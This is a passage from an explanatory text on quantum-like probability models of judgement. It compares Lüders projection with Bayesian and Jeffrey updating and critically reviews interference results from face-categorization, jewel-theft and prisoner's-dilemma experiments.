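Larger subspaces remove the symmetry. The bad-attack axis lies inside the "bad" plane, so "bad" is certain after "bad-attack", while "bad-attack" has a probability of .5 after "bad". This example also counters a further objection in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, that the Lüders probability is always 0 or 1 for compatible events. The objection is correct for single axes. The paper rejects the appeal to larger subspaces, but the .5 is an ordinary conditional probability, and the proof above shows that projection always agrees with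 Bayesian conditioning in such cases.

### Propagation followed by conditioning

Leifer and Spekkens (2013), in *Towards a Formulation of Quantum Theory as a Causally Neutral Theory of Bayesian Inference*, argue that projection combines two operations, only one of which is conditioning. They reason that conditioning revises beliefs about the same thing, whereas projection takes a belief about a system before a measurement and returns a belief about the system afterwards.

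Conditioning on an observation does not by itself account for changes made by the act of observing. Suppose 80% of the matches in a box are good and the rest are duds. Someone strikes one and it lights. Conditioning on the flame raises the probability that the match was good before it was struck from .80 to 1. But the match is now burnt. To reach that belief, one must first work out what striking does to a match, which gives an 80% chance of a burnt match and a 20% chance of a dud. Leifer and Spekkens call this step belief propagation. Conditioning on the flame then raises the probability that the match is burnt to 1.

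The same two steps produce the Lüders rule. Start with the density matrix of (√.1, √.1, √.4, √.4) and suppose that the participant has named a category but the psychologist has not heard which. Propagation sets every entry that links a "good" state to a "bad" one to zero:

| | Good-attack | Good-withdraw | Bad-attack | Bad-withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-attack | .1 | .1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good-withdraw | .1 | .1 | 0 | 0 |
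| Bad-attack | 0 | 0 | .4 | .4 |
| Bad-withdraw | 0 | 0 | .4 | .4 |

The psychologist then hears "bad", deletes the "good" block and divides the rest by .8. This step is ordinary conditioning, because the psychologist learns which of two alternatives, with probabilities .20 and .80, is true. The result is the density matrix of (0, 0, √.5, √.5), as before.

In ordinary probability, the propagation step can change nothing. Looking at a die does not turn it over, so the same beliefs can apply to its state before and after the look. Leifer and Spekkens prove that a quantum measurement that gives any information about a system must disturb it, so projection can never be conditioning alone. Kostecki (2014), in *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections*, likewise notes that the propagation step has no counterpart in ordinary probability, and so cannot be a generalisation of Bayes'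 rule.

For a mixture of the four basis states, the entries linking "good" to "bad" are zero from the start, so propagation changes nothing and only the Bayesian step is left.

Leifer and Spekkens's formula for conditioning revises beliefs about the system as it was before the measurement. It replaces ρ with √ρ P √ρ / Tr(ρP), where √ρ is the matrix that gives ρ when multiplied by itself. For the mixture (.1, .1, .4, .4), this gives the familiar (0, 0, .5, .5). But if ρ describes a single known vector, the formula returns ρ unchanged, whatever the answer, because the theorist already knew the earlier state exactly.

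In sorted trials, this means that a participant in a superposition who says "bad" reveals nothing about their earlier state of mind. The change comes entirely from settling the question. This fits the idea that answering creates an opinion, but it weakens the comparison with Bayesian learning. This account fits told trials less well, because the participant learns something about the face.

Physicists have not agreed on a replacement for Bayes' rule. Leifer and Spekkens compare several candidates and find none uniquely compelling. According to AlphaGalileo's *Probability theorem gets quantum makeover after 250 years* (2025), Ge Bai, Francesco Buscemi and Valerio Scarani have since derived a quantum Bayes' rule from a fundamental principle.

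### News that only changes the odds

So far the news has always made a category certain. Often it only makes one more likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who doubted that people ever learn anything with complete certainty, proposed a rule for such cases. If the news changes the probability of E to λ, then

new p(H) = λ × p(H given E) + (1 − λ) × p(H given not E)

Setting λ to 1 gives Bayesian conditioning.

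Suppose a participant assigns probabilities of .1, .1, .6 and .2 to the four basis states, so that "bad" has probability .80 and attacking .70. A clearer photograph then makes the face look friendlier, and the probability of "bad" falls to .30. The participant still attacks 75% of bad faces and 50% of good ones, so the new probability of attacking is .30 × .75 + .70 × .50 = .575. The four probabilities become .35, .35, .225 and .075.

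The rule assumes that the news changes only the participant's belief about the category. If the clearer photograph also showed a weapon, the participant might attack more than 75% of the faces they considered bad, and the calculation would no longer hold.

Hellmann, Kamiński and Kostecki (2014), in *Quantum collapse rules from the maximum relative entropy principle*, derive a quantum counterpart. It projects the state onto each category separately, rescales each result, and combines them with the new weights:

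ρ′ = λ PρP / Tr(ρP) + (1 − λ) P̄ρP̄ / Tr(ρP̄)

Here P̄ is the projector onto "not E". For the superposition (√.1, √.1, √.6, √.2), the result is a mixture of (0, 0, √.75, √.25) with weight .30 and (√.5, √.5, 0, 0) with weight .70. The probabilities of the four basis states are again .35, .35, .225 and .075.

The two rules give different results when the news confirms the probabilities the person already held. If λ is .80 in the example, Jeffrey's rule changes nothing, but its quantum counterpart still turns the superposition into a mixture. For a question whose "yes" corresponds to an equal blend of all four basis states, (.5, .5, .5, .5), the probability of yes falls from .86 before the update to .80 × .47 + .20 × .50 = .47 after it.

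Hellmann and colleagues derive the Lüders rule by choosing the new state that is hardest to distinguish from the old one, as measured by relative entropy. For ordinary probabilities, relative entropy is the sum over all cases of the old probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one. It is zero if nothing changes and infinite if the new distribution excludes something the old one allowed. The Lüders rule does exclude things, so they derive it as a limit, letting λ approach 1. Kostecki also derives it without a limit, by restricting relative entropy to the subspace that fits the new information.

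Minimising relative entropy also gives Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule in ordinary probability, so Hellmann and colleagues regard all these rules as cases of one principle of inference. This supports the analogy with Bayes better than a similarity of formulas would. But the result depends on the choice of measure, as it does with Brody's distance. Kostecki reports that some other distances do not lead to the Lüders rule when the starting state is a mixture, and he treats the choice as a convention about which aspects of a state are important.

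The derivation also restricts the candidates to states with no links between "good" and "bad". This suits someone who has settled on a category, when the psychologist knows which one only with probability λ. But a participant who glimpses a better photograph may be no closer to settling. Without this restriction, if the new state only has to give "bad" a probability of .30, the vector at the smallest angle to the old one is (√.35, √.35, √.225, √.075), which is still a superposition. The two versions assign the same probabilities to categories and actions, so a modeller would need an incompatible question to tell them apart.

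The combined formula also describes the average participant in the face task if all participants start in the same state. For type b faces, λ is .60 on told trials, and on sorted trials it is the share of those faces that participants themselves call bad.

### Reviving a hypothesis with probability zero

Bayesian conditioning can never raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero. The probability of "H and E" cannot exceed that of H, so if p(H) is zero, p(H and E)/p(E) is zero too. A hypothesis with probability one likewise stays at one. Statisticians therefore recommend giving even improbable hypotheses some small probability. They call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

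Projection can raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero if the evidence is incompatible with it. Suppose the state is (1, 0) and H corresponds to the direction (0, 1), so H has probability zero. The evidence E corresponds to the direction halfway between them, (√.5, √.5), and has probability .5. After E is observed, the state is (√.5, √.5), and H has probability .5.

If E and H are compatible and H has probability zero, projecting onto E cannot raise that probability. Projecting onto E and then onto H gives the same result as projecting onto H first, which already leaves the zero vector. Projection also cannot handle evidence that had probability zero, which is why it failed earlier when a participant's category was corrected. The quantum counterpart of Jeffrey's rule has the same limitation because it cannot give weight to a category that had none.

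Projection can raise a hypothesis H from zero probability to at most 1 − p(E), where E is the evidence. This limit holds because the squared overlap between the old and new states is always p(E), and H is at right angles to the old state. Evidence that seemed 90% likely can therefore raise H to at most .10, and a larger increase requires more surprising evidence, which seems sensible.

Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, illustrate the idea with a detective who divides suspicion between two suspects and has never considered a third. If the state is (√.5, √.5, 0) and the evidence corresponds to an equal blend of the second and third suspects, (0, √.5, √.5), the evidence has probability .25. After the update, the second and third suspects each have probability .5, and the first has probability 0.

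The third axis must be in the model from the start, even though the detective is unaware of it. The calculation therefore shows how someone could begin to take a neglected possibility seriously, but not how they first think of it.

### The jewel theft experiments

Basieva and colleagues tested Cromwell's rule with a detective story, using 57 students in one experiment and 58 in another. In the story, Jane finds that her valuable jewellery is gone from an unsecured box in her bedroom. Participants divided 100 points of probability among nine characters, including Jane, and "others". The story made Jane's husband John and her eleven-year-old son Chad look innocent. In the first experiment, 76% of participants gave Chad exactly zero and nobody gave him more than 10%.

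The researchers then split the participants into two groups. After learning that Chad had secretly taken a car with a friend, crashed it, and needed money for the repairs, one group rated all the suspects again. The other group read the same story as a claim, rated how likely it was to be true, learned that Chad had stolen the jewels, and rated the claim again. The second experiment repeated the design with John, whose motive was a secret gambling debt.

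| Average judgement | Chad | John |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, before any motive | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Guilty, after learning the motive | 34% | 39% |
| Claim about the motive is true, on first reading it | 40% | 41% |
| Claim is true, given that he is guilty | 79% | 83% |

Under Bayes' rule, learning the motive should multiply the probability of guilt by the same factor as learning of guilt multiplies the probability of the motive. The averages give factors of about 23 and 2 for Chad, and about 24 and 2 for John. Basieva and colleagues calculated the ratios for each participant and compared the groups with a rank-based test. The difference was significant in both experiments (p = .000005 for Chad and .000002 for John). It remained significant (p = .006 and .004) when they excluded the 23 participants in each experiment who had done badly on easy comprehension questions.

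About 20% of participants who learned the motive went from zero or nearly zero to more than 50%. Basieva and colleagues suggest that a typed zero probably stood for a tiny number such as .00001, but Bayes' rule still does not explain such large increases. With the other figures in the table, Chad would have needed an initial probability of about 17% to reach 34%. His average initial probability of 1.5% should have risen only to about 3%.

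The quantum-like model also needs the initial probability to be more than zero. The participants who rated the claim again had just learned that Chad was the thief. The Lüders rule gives no result for anyone who had truly given him zero, yet these participants answered without apparent difficulty. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how far a small probability can jump, and do not show that people revive impossible hypotheses.

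The two rules differ greatly in how far they can raise a belief. If people initially give John a 1.6% chance of being guilty and think his gambling debt 41% likely, learning of the debt can raise that chance to at most 3.9% under Bayesian conditioning and about 71% under projection. The 28 participants who learned of the debt put his chance of guilt at 39% on average, far above the Bayesian limit and well below the projection limit. But three of them put it above 90%, which projection can explain only if they found the debt much less likely than 41%.

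Bayes' rule could explain the results if the 40% and 41% are not the right figures to use. Participants gave them after reading a detailed claim, which may itself have made the claim seem more likely. Bayes' rule requires the probability they would have given before anyone mentioned a crashed car or a gambling debt. If that probability was about 3.5%, the averages fit Bayes' rule for both Chad and John. People would plausibly think it unlikely that an eleven-year-old had crashed a car and owed money for it, but the experiments did not measure this probability.

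As a related check, Basieva and colleagues suggest asking how likely the motive would be if each suspect in turn were guilty, and calculating its overall probability from the answers instead of asking for it directly. If the violation shrank, part of it would come from how people estimate the motive.

They also considered Shafer's theory of belief functions, which assigns belief to groups of possibilities. A participant might give 10% to a group made up of the family, the neighbours and others, without dividing it further. News about Chad could then move the whole 10% to him. But in the simple version they tried, the other groups keep their shares, whereas in the experiment the average for the cleaner fell from 28% to 16% and for the burglar from 24% to 17%.

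The quantum-like account is only an illustration. Basieva and colleagues chose the projector after seeing the data, so that it would turn the initial averages into the updated ones. The match is unsurprising, because some projection can turn any state into any other that is not at right angles to it.

Their choices can still be compared with the judgements they did not use. In the version with all ten options, both Chad's guilt and the motive are single directions. The symmetry described earlier therefore requires the probability of the motive given Chad's guilt to equal the probability of his guilt given the motive, which is .34. Participants put the probability of the motive given his guilt at 79%. The direction chosen for the motive, once rescaled to length one, gives the motive a probability of .77 before the news, compared with the participants' 40%. Reversing the signs of Chad's and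 the neighbour Mary's amplitudes would reduce this to .39 without changing any suspect's probability, but the data do not determine those signs.

A simplified version with five options does better. It represents the motive as a three-dimensional subspace, the motive's initial probability is .27, and the probability of Chad's guilt rises from 0 to .65. If Chad's initial probability is tiny instead of zero, the probability of the motive given his guilt is .72, which is closer to the .79 that participants gave. A proper test would fix the subspace from some of the judgements and use it to predict the others.

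## What happens when the category stays unknown

In the face task, projection and Bayesian conditioning give the same predictions for what a participant does after learning the category. Their predictions can differ for action-only trials. On those trials the modeller does not project the state, so its "good" and "bad" parts both remain until the participant acts, and both contribute to the choice.

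The simplest model that shows this, from Busemeyer and colleagues, has two dimensions instead of four. "Good" and "bad" are one pair of axes, and "attack" and "withdraw" are a second pair in the same plane, at an angle to the first, so category and action are incompatible.

### Two routes to the same action

Let q_G and q_B be the amplitudes of "good" and "bad" once the participant has seen the face, and let U_AG and U_AB be the amplitudes for moving from "good" to "attack" and from "bad" to "attack". The amplitude of each route to "attack" is the product of the amplitudes of its two steps, so the route through "good" has amplitude q_G × U_AG.

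If the participant names a category, the projection leaves only one route open. Over all sorted trials, the probabilities of the two routes add up, as the law of total probability requires:

p_T(attack) = |q_G|²|U_AG|² + |q_B|²|U_AB|²

If nobody names the category, the two amplitudes add first, and the Born rule then squares the size of the sum:

p(attack) = |q_G|²|U_AG|² + |q_B|²|U_AB|² + 2|q_G||U_AG||q_B||U_AB| cos θ

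The last part is the cross term, which is the model's interference effect. It appears for the same reason that (x + y)² equals x² + y² + 2xy. The factor cos θ is there because amplitudes can be complex.

Suppose a participant would call a type b face good with probability .2, and attacks with probability .4 after "good" and .6 after "bad". The two routes to attacking have probabilities .2 × .4 = .08 and .8 × .6 = .48, for a total of .56. The cross term is 2 × √(.08 × .48) × cos θ, or about .39 cos θ. When the category is unknown, the probability of attacking can therefore range from about .17 to .95.

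| θ | cos θ | Attack | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | .95 | .05 |
| 70.5° | 1/3 | .69 | .31 |
| 90° | 0 | .56 | .44 |
| 109.5° | −1/3 | .43 | .57 |
| 180° | −1 | .17 | .83 |

Busemeyer and colleagues observed a rate of 69% for narrow faces, above the 40% to 60% range that the law of total probability allows. The cross term moves the rate above that range when θ is less than about 84 degrees and below it when θ is more than about 114 degrees.

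### What the phase is

One can draw a complex amplitude as an arrow on a flat sheet, separate from the arrow that represents the whole state. The arrow's length is the size of the amplitude, and its direction is the phase. In the example, the arrow for the route through "good" has length .28, and the arrow for the route through "bad" has length .69. Adding the amplitudes means placing the arrows end to end, and θ is the angle between their directions. If they point the same way, the sum has length .98, which squares to .95. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has length .41, which squares to .17.

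Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. So θ depends on the phases in the starting state and on those that deliberation adds. Only the difference in angle between the two routes matters, since turning both arrows by the same amount doesn't change the length of their sum.

Angles of 0 and 180 degrees correspond to ordinary positive and negative numbers. With these two angles alone, the two-state model could give only .95 or .17 here, so it needs complex amplitudes to reach .69.

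The same formula describes a physics experiment in which a particle can pass through either of two slits. If a detector records which slit the particle uses, the probabilities add; otherwise, the amplitudes add. *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues, 2014) likens sorted trials to runs in which the detector is on. But a physicist can calculate θ beforehand from the lengths of the two paths, and a psychologist has no comparable measurement. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues had expected naming a category to interfere with the decision, but they could not predict the direction or size of the effect.

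Researchers therefore usually estimate cos θ from the data. Khrennikov (2007), in *Quantum-like model of cognitive decision making and information processing*, divides the observed gap by the largest cross term the formula allows. He calls the result the coefficient of interference, and it equals cos θ whenever it lies between −1 and 1. In the example it is .13/.39, or 1/3.

*Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks* (2014) varies the phase θ from 0 to 360 degrees in its calculations for a gambling task, and concludes that a free phase allows a modeller to obtain a desired probability. According to *The Dutch's Real World Financial Institute* (2017), how to set interference terms is still an open question, and modellers usually adjust them by hand once they know the outcome. It proposes a rule that derives the phase from the similarity between certain lists of probabilities.

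A single attack rate cannot test a formula that can produce almost any rate. For one type of face, the two-state model has three adjustable numbers (the probability of "good", the probability of attacking after "good", and cos θ) to fit four rates from the experiment. A fairer test is to estimate the phase θ in one set of conditions and use it to predict the results in another. *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* (Basu, 2026) proposes this test for a virtual-reality navigation experiment and adds that the prediction should be more accurate than those of ordinary models with memory and context.

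Cheon and Takahashi (2010), in *Interference and inequality in quantum decision theory*, made a rough check of this kind with four prisoner's dilemma experiments. Their version of the model has two phases, and they assumed that players thought their opponent was equally likely to defect or cooperate. One pair of phases fitted three of the experiments, but no pair on the fourth experiment's curve fitted any of the others. They considered the data too few and too imprecise to decide either way.

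### Why a Markov model has no cross term

Wang and Busemeyer prove in four steps that a Markov model has no cross term if deliberation works the same way on every kind of trial, regardless of how many states the model has or how it moves between them.

1. Let φ list the probabilities of all the states after the participant sees the face. On sorted trials, ordinary conditioning turns φ into φ_G after the answer "good" and into φ_B after "bad".
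2. Weighting these two lists by the probabilities of the answers recovers the original: φ = p(G)φ_G + p(B)φ_B.
3. Deliberation multiplies the list by a transition matrix T, a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state. On action-only trials the participant starts from φ. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so Tφ = p(G)Tφ_G + p(B)Tφ_B.
4. Adding up the entries for the states in which the participant attacks gives p(attack) = p(G) p(attack given G) + p(B) p(attack given B), with nothing left over.

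The quantum-like model works the same way through step 3. Its starting state is also a weighted sum, √p(G) ψ_G + √p(B) ψ_B, and deliberation also distributes over that sum. The two models differ only at the end, where the quantum-like model squares its amplitudes after adding them.

In a Markov model, 20 of 100 participants who see the face on an action-only trial have already settled on "good" and 80 on "bad", although nobody has asked them to categorize it. Eight of the 20 attack, and so do 48 of the 80, for a total of 56. Asking them for the category first would not change whether they attack.

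An ordinary probability model can avoid the proof's conclusion if sorting changes how people deliberate. If saying "bad" aloud makes people more careful, for example, one matrix T no longer describes both sorted and action-only trials. Tull and Ozawa (2026) similarly conclude in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that classical models can produce an interference effect only if answering changes the mental state. They therefore distinguish the interference effect, a difference between observed rates, from the interference of superpositions, which is one possible cause of it.

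A modeller can also add states. Busemeyer and colleagues considered a fifth state, neither good nor bad, that people enter only on action-only trials. They did not pursue it because it could fit any result of their experiment. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, prove a similar result for the prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary probability model that allows some players to be unsure what the opponent will do can match any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. A gap between sorted and action-only trials therefore rules out a Markov model with a fixed T but not ordinary probability.

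### Double stochasticity

In the two-state quantum-like model, the cross terms for attacking and withdrawing must instead cancel, whatever the starting state. A participant must either attack or withdraw, so the two open probabilities add up to one, and the route probabilities already add up to one without the cross terms.

Each cross term has its own angle. Changing the phase of q_B shifts both angles by the same amount, so the terms can cancel for every starting state only if they are equal in size and their angles are 180 degrees apart. Equal size means that

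|U_AG||U_AB| = |U_WG||U_WB|

where U_WG and U_WB are the amplitudes for moving to "withdraw". Write a for the probability of attacking after "good" and c for the probability of attacking after "bad". Squaring both sides gives ac = (1 − a)(1 − c). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − a − c + ac, so

a + c = 1

The probabilities of moving from category to action then form a table in which the rows add up to one as well as the columns:

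| | From "good" | From "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To "attack" | .4 | .6 | 1 |
| To "withdraw" | .6 | .4 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | |

Mathematicians call a table of probabilities doubly stochastic when each row and each column adds up to one. In a Markov model, only the columns have to add up to one, because a person in a given category state must choose one of the possible actions.

The symmetry of single directions gives the same result, because it makes a and c equal to the probabilities of calling a face good or bad just after attacking it, and those add up to one.

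The constraint is odd as a claim about psychology. A participant who matched the task's odds would satisfy it, since .70 and .30 add up to one. But a more aggressive participant who attacked 80% of the time in one category and 50% in the other would violate it, and there is no obvious reason people could not behave that way.

Busemeyer and colleagues checked their data against the two-state model's constraint that the two attack rates add up to 1. For narrow faces the rates were .43 and .63, which add up to 1.06, close enough for the model to use .40 and .60. For wide faces the rates were .36 and .53, which add up to only .89, so the researchers rejected the two-state model. The constraint fails by more in two studies by Shafir and Tversky. In their prisoner's dilemma study, the defection rates of 97% and 84% add up to 1.81. In their gambling study, 69% of people accepted a second bet after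 winning the first and 59% after losing it, for a sum of 1.28.

The four-state model avoids the problem because it represents "attack" and "bad" as planes, and the argument from symmetry applies only to single directions. Double stochasticity still holds for the four-by-four table of probabilities of moving between basis states, but Busemeyer and colleagues note that none of the experiments they review measured that table. The larger model therefore fits more data partly because its version of the constraint is much harder to test.

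### When the cross term vanishes

For a space of any size, let P_G and P_B be the projectors for "good" and "bad", and let Q be the projector for attacking once the participant has weighed the payoffs. Since P_G and P_B together leave the whole state intact, Qψ = QP_Gψ + QP_Bψ. Squaring the length of this sum, as Nasu and Maruyama do for the prisoner's dilemma, gives the total probability plus

Δ = ⟨ψ, (P_B Q P_G + P_G Q P_B) ψ⟩

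where the angle brackets stand for an overlap. Δ is the cross term. It measures how far the part of the state that reaches "attack" through "good" overlaps with the part that reaches it through "bad".

If Q is compatible with the category projectors, Δ is zero, because P_B Q P_G equals Q P_B P_G, and projecting any state onto "good" and then onto "bad" gives zero. Q is compatible in the four-state model if the payoffs only rotate the state within the "good" plane and within the "bad" plane. In the example, the "good" route then ends on the good-attack axis with amplitude √.08, and the "bad" route ends on the bad-attack axis with amplitude √.48. These axes are at right angles, so the squared amplitudes add up to .56. Busemeyer and colleagues found that their model predicted no interference until they also let beliefs shift during deliberation, so that someone inclined to attack comes to think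 the face is bad.

Incompatibility makes interference possible but does not guarantee it. The cross term is still zero if the participant is already certain of the category, if one of the two routes never leads to attacking, or if θ is 90 degrees.

The cross term also disappears if the participant silently settles on a category before acting, because it depends on the entries of the density matrix that link "good" to "bad", and settling sets those entries to zero. A quantum-like model can therefore explain a gap only if at least some people act without deciding which category the face belongs to.

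Finally, interference can cancel in a group's average while remaining in each person. Cheon and Takahashi note that this happens in a mixture of states with random phases. If half of the participants in the example have cos θ = 1/3 and the other half have cos θ = −1/3, the two halves attack at rates of .69 and .43, and the group's average is .56. So an average gap of zero does not show that a Markov model describes the individuals.

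### How large the cross term can be

The overlap between two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. So in a space with any number of dimensions, the cross term is at most the value it has when cos θ is 1, and Khrennikov's coefficient stays between −1 and 1.

In the gambling study, 36% of people accepted the second bet when they did not know how the first had turned out. Assuming that winning and losing were equally likely, Khrennikov calculated a coefficient of −.44 for accepting and .79 for declining, both within the range of a cosine. In the prisoner's dilemma study, players cooperated 3% or 16% of the time when they knew the opponent's move, depending on the move, and 37% of the time when they did not. If the opponent's two moves are equally likely, the coefficient for cooperating is 3.98, which is too large to be a cosine. Khrennikov replaced the cosine with a related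 function that can exceed one, and concluded that the data fit neither ordinary probability nor standard quantum theory.

Whatever the odds on the opponent's move, the probability of an action when that move is unknown cannot exceed the sum of the action's probabilities in the two known cases. For cooperating, this sum is .03 + .16 = .19, about half of the observed .37. The limit applies to every model that treats hearing the opponent's move as a projection of the undecided state and keeps the rest of the decision process the same whether or not the move is known. The four-state model can therefore fit these three rates only approximately, as Busemeyer and colleagues say it does.

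Cheon and Takahashi avoid the limit by treating not knowing the opponent's move as a projection too. They project the belief state onto a blend of "defects" and "cooperates", then rescale the result to length one. Rescaling widens the range of possible rates, which for the same study runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If the odds on the opponent's move are also unknown, every rate is possible.

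## Experiments that compare known and unknown categories

Researchers have used the face task to compare attack rates on sorted and action-only trials in about 900 people. Similar comparisons are possible with the prisoner's dilemma, where the unknown is the opponent's move, and with a two-stage gamble, where it is the result of the earlier bet.

### The first two face studies

Townsend and his co-workers gave 138 participants six blocks of sorted trials and two further blocks containing sorted trials, action-only trials and trials that asked only for the category. They compared each participant's attack rates on sorted and action-only trials with a chi-square test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain. If sorting made no difference, about 7 of the 138 should have shown a significant gap at the 5% level. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, 38 showed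 one for narrow faces and 34 for wide faces.

A quarter of the participants is far more than would be expected by chance, but the test doesn't distinguish people who attacked more often after sorting from people who attacked less often. Townsend's team published the test results without the attack rates, so readers can't tell whether sorting tended to make people attack more or less often.

Busemeyer and colleagues repeated the study partly to get the missing rates. Their 26 students came to the laboratory on two consecutive days. In the first six blocks, students chose the category and then the action on half of the trials, and reversed the order on the other half. In the seventh block, they answered only one question per trial. Each student contributed 51 sorted trials and 17 action-only trials for each type of face. Narrow faces were type b for everyone.

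| | Called bad | Attack after "good" | Attack after "bad" | Total, sorted | Action-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type b | .83 | .41 | .63 | .59 | .69 |
| Type g | .16 | .35 | .52 | .37 | .39 |

For type b faces, 20 of the 26 students attacked more often on action-only trials, and the average gap was significant (p = .018). Its standard error was .034, so the true gap could plausibly be from about .02 to .16. The action-only rate also exceeds both sorted rates, so silent sorting cannot explain the gap if the students acted on each category as they did on sorted trials.

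The students attacked 69 in a hundred type b faces when they did not sort them first and 59 when they did. Attacking a type b face is rewarded only slightly more often than withdrawing, so the ten extra attacks earned less than one extra reward on average. The students would hardly have learned from feedback that they did better without sorting.

On the reversed trials, the students chose an action first and named the category afterwards, so when they acted they were no more committed to a category than on action-only trials. Yet they attacked 60% of type b faces, almost the same rate as on sorted trials. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest, following Townsend, that people who expect both questions sort the face in their heads first and then report the answers in the order requested. When the researchers analysed the reversed trials as if the category had come first, they got attack rates of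 45% after "good" and 64% after "bad", close to the rates on real sorted trials.

Another explanation is that something changed in the seventh block, which contained all the action-only trials. These trials were shorter, with one question and briefer feedback. The researchers saw no systematic change in choices over the first six blocks, which counts against a gradual drift but not against a shift when the format changed. They report that each student's gap was very similar whether calculated from the sorted or the reversed trials (a correlation of .92). But both calculations use the same 17 action-only trials, so a student who happened to attack unusually often on those trials would show a large gap both times.

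### Three larger experiments

Wang and Busemeyer ran three experiments with more people and less training. In the first, 169 students completed two blocks of sorted trials and then a stage with category-only and action-only trials. The researchers compared the second sorted block with the last stage. They randomly assigned whether narrow or wide faces were type b for 108 of the students. The gap was slightly larger when narrow faces were type b, but the overall pattern was the same.

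The second experiment, with 286 students, added told trials and cut the time for each answer from ten seconds to five. A block of sorted trials preceded a block that mixed told and action-only trials, and the students went through this sequence twice. The third experiment, with 266 students, used the same procedure but changed the reward rate, which is the chance that attacking a bad face or withdrawing from a good one is rewarded. The rate was .60 for 129 students and .80 for the other 137, compared with .70 in all the earlier experiments.

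The psychologist Robert Nosofsky also repeated the second experiment with 18 people and longer training, and Wang and Busemeyer report his results in a footnote. The table gives the interference effects, where a positive number means that people attacked more often when the category had not been settled.

| Experiment | People | Reward rate | Type b, sorted | Type b, told | Type g, sorted | Type g, told |
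|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 study | 26 | .70 | .09 | – | .01 | – |
| 2016, first | 169 | .70 | .04 | – | .01 | – |
| 2016, second | 286 | .70 | .04 | .03 | .00 | −.03 |
| 2016, third | 129 | .60 | .03 | .06 | .00 | −.02 |
| 2016, third | 137 | .80 | .00 | .04 | .01 | −.07 |
| Nosofsky | 18 | .70 | .11 | .04 | .00 | .00 |
| First and second, pooled | 455 | .70 | .035 | – | .008 | – |

The pooled row gives the best estimate of the effect of sorting at the original reward rate. Sorting lowers the attack rate on type b faces by .035 (95% confidence interval .018 to .053). For type g faces the gap is .008, and its interval, −.008 to .023, includes zero, so sorting has no detectable average effect on them.

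This is well under half the gap in the 2009 study. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that the shorter training weakened the effect, and Nosofsky's .11 after six training blocks is consistent with this. But the two large gaps also come from the two smallest samples. If individual gaps varied as much among Nosofsky's 18 participants as in the larger experiments, their average would have a standard error of about .045, which would put his result less than two standard errors above .035. An experiment that gave some people long training and others short training would show whether training length affects the gap.

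The larger experiments also weaken the most striking result from 2009, that people attack more often when they haven't reported a category than after calling the face bad. The two rates were .59 and .58 in the first experiment. In the second they were .60 and .61, so the action-only rate fell inside the range that the law of total probability allows. Participants in the second experiment attacked at a rate of .37 after "good" and .61 after "bad". To reach .60 without reporting a category, they would have to privately judge 96% of type b faces to be bad (.04 × .37 + .96 × .61 = .60). They called 76% bad when they reported the category.

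A silent rate of 96% seems unlikely. In the first experiment, people called about 80% of type b faces bad whether or not they had to choose an action afterwards, so the share doesn't seem to depend much on the rest of the task. But nobody can observe silent sorting, so the argument against a Markov model depends on the assumption that people sort faces into each category about as often when nobody asks them to as when they are asked.

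Raising the reward rate to .80 appeared to remove the gap for type b faces. Participants in that group also acted more decisively, attacking 75% of the type b faces they called bad and 26% of those they called good. But the evidence that the reward rate itself matters is weak. In the .60 group the gap was .03, with a standard error of .014, and in the .80 group it was about zero. If the second figure has a similar standard error, the difference between the groups is only about 1.5 times its own standard error.

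The order of the blocks is another concern, because each action-only block came after the sorted block used for comparison. If participants were learning to play better, they would attack type b faces more often and type g faces less often over time. The gap for type g faces would then be negative, but it was zero or slightly positive. A drift towards attacking everything would have raised both rates. Neither drift alone fits the results, although a mixture of the two could.

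### Differences between people

An average gap of .035 could mean that everyone attacks slightly more often without sorting, or that some people attack much more often and others less. In the first 2016 experiment, individual gaps had a standard deviation of .19 for type b faces and .17 for type g faces. Most of this spread is noise. Each person's gap compares 17 sorted trials with 17 action-only trials, and for someone who attacks about half the time, chance alone produces a standard deviation of .17.

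Wang and Busemeyer tested whether individual participants' gaps were larger than chance would produce. They calculated a chi-square statistic for each of the 169 participants and compared the results with the distribution expected if nobody had a real gap. The observed and chance distributions differed for both types of face (p < .005 for type b and p < .0005 for type g). For type g faces, 33 people had a statistic in the top tenth of the chance distribution, compared with the 17 expected by chance. The researchers concluded that people have real gaps for type g faces, but that these cancel out in the average.

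The comparison assumes that the statistic can take any value, but with so few trials it can take only a limited number. A participant lands in the lowest quarter of the expected distribution only by attacking the same number of faces on both kinds of trial. Someone who attacks half the time does this by chance 14% of the time, so the lowest quarter should contain about 23 people instead of 42. It contained 25 for type b faces and 20 for type g faces. By the same calculation, the top tenth should contain about 21 people. It contained 21 for type b faces and 33 for type g faces, so an excess remains only for type g.

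The first experiment shows a small average shift for type b faces, but little sign that sorting affects people differently on them. For type g faces, sorting probably shifts some people in opposite directions, so the zero average is weak evidence that the cross term is absent.

Across the first two experiments, a person's gap for one type of face was only weakly correlated with their gap for the other (−.10, just significant at p = .03). One would expect a negative correlation if some people rely slightly more on the shape of the face when they don't have to name a category, since they would then attack more type b faces and fewer type g faces.

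### Naming a category and being told it

Participants in Wang and Busemeyer's first experiment seemed to treat their own answers as new information. The second experiment therefore added told trials, in which the computer gave the category, to compare responses when participants labeled a face "bad" themselves with responses when the computer did. In the table below, the first two rows give the attack rates for type b faces, and the last two give the chance that attacking is rewarded.

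| Type b faces | After "good" | After "bad" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate, sorted | .37 | .61 | .24 |
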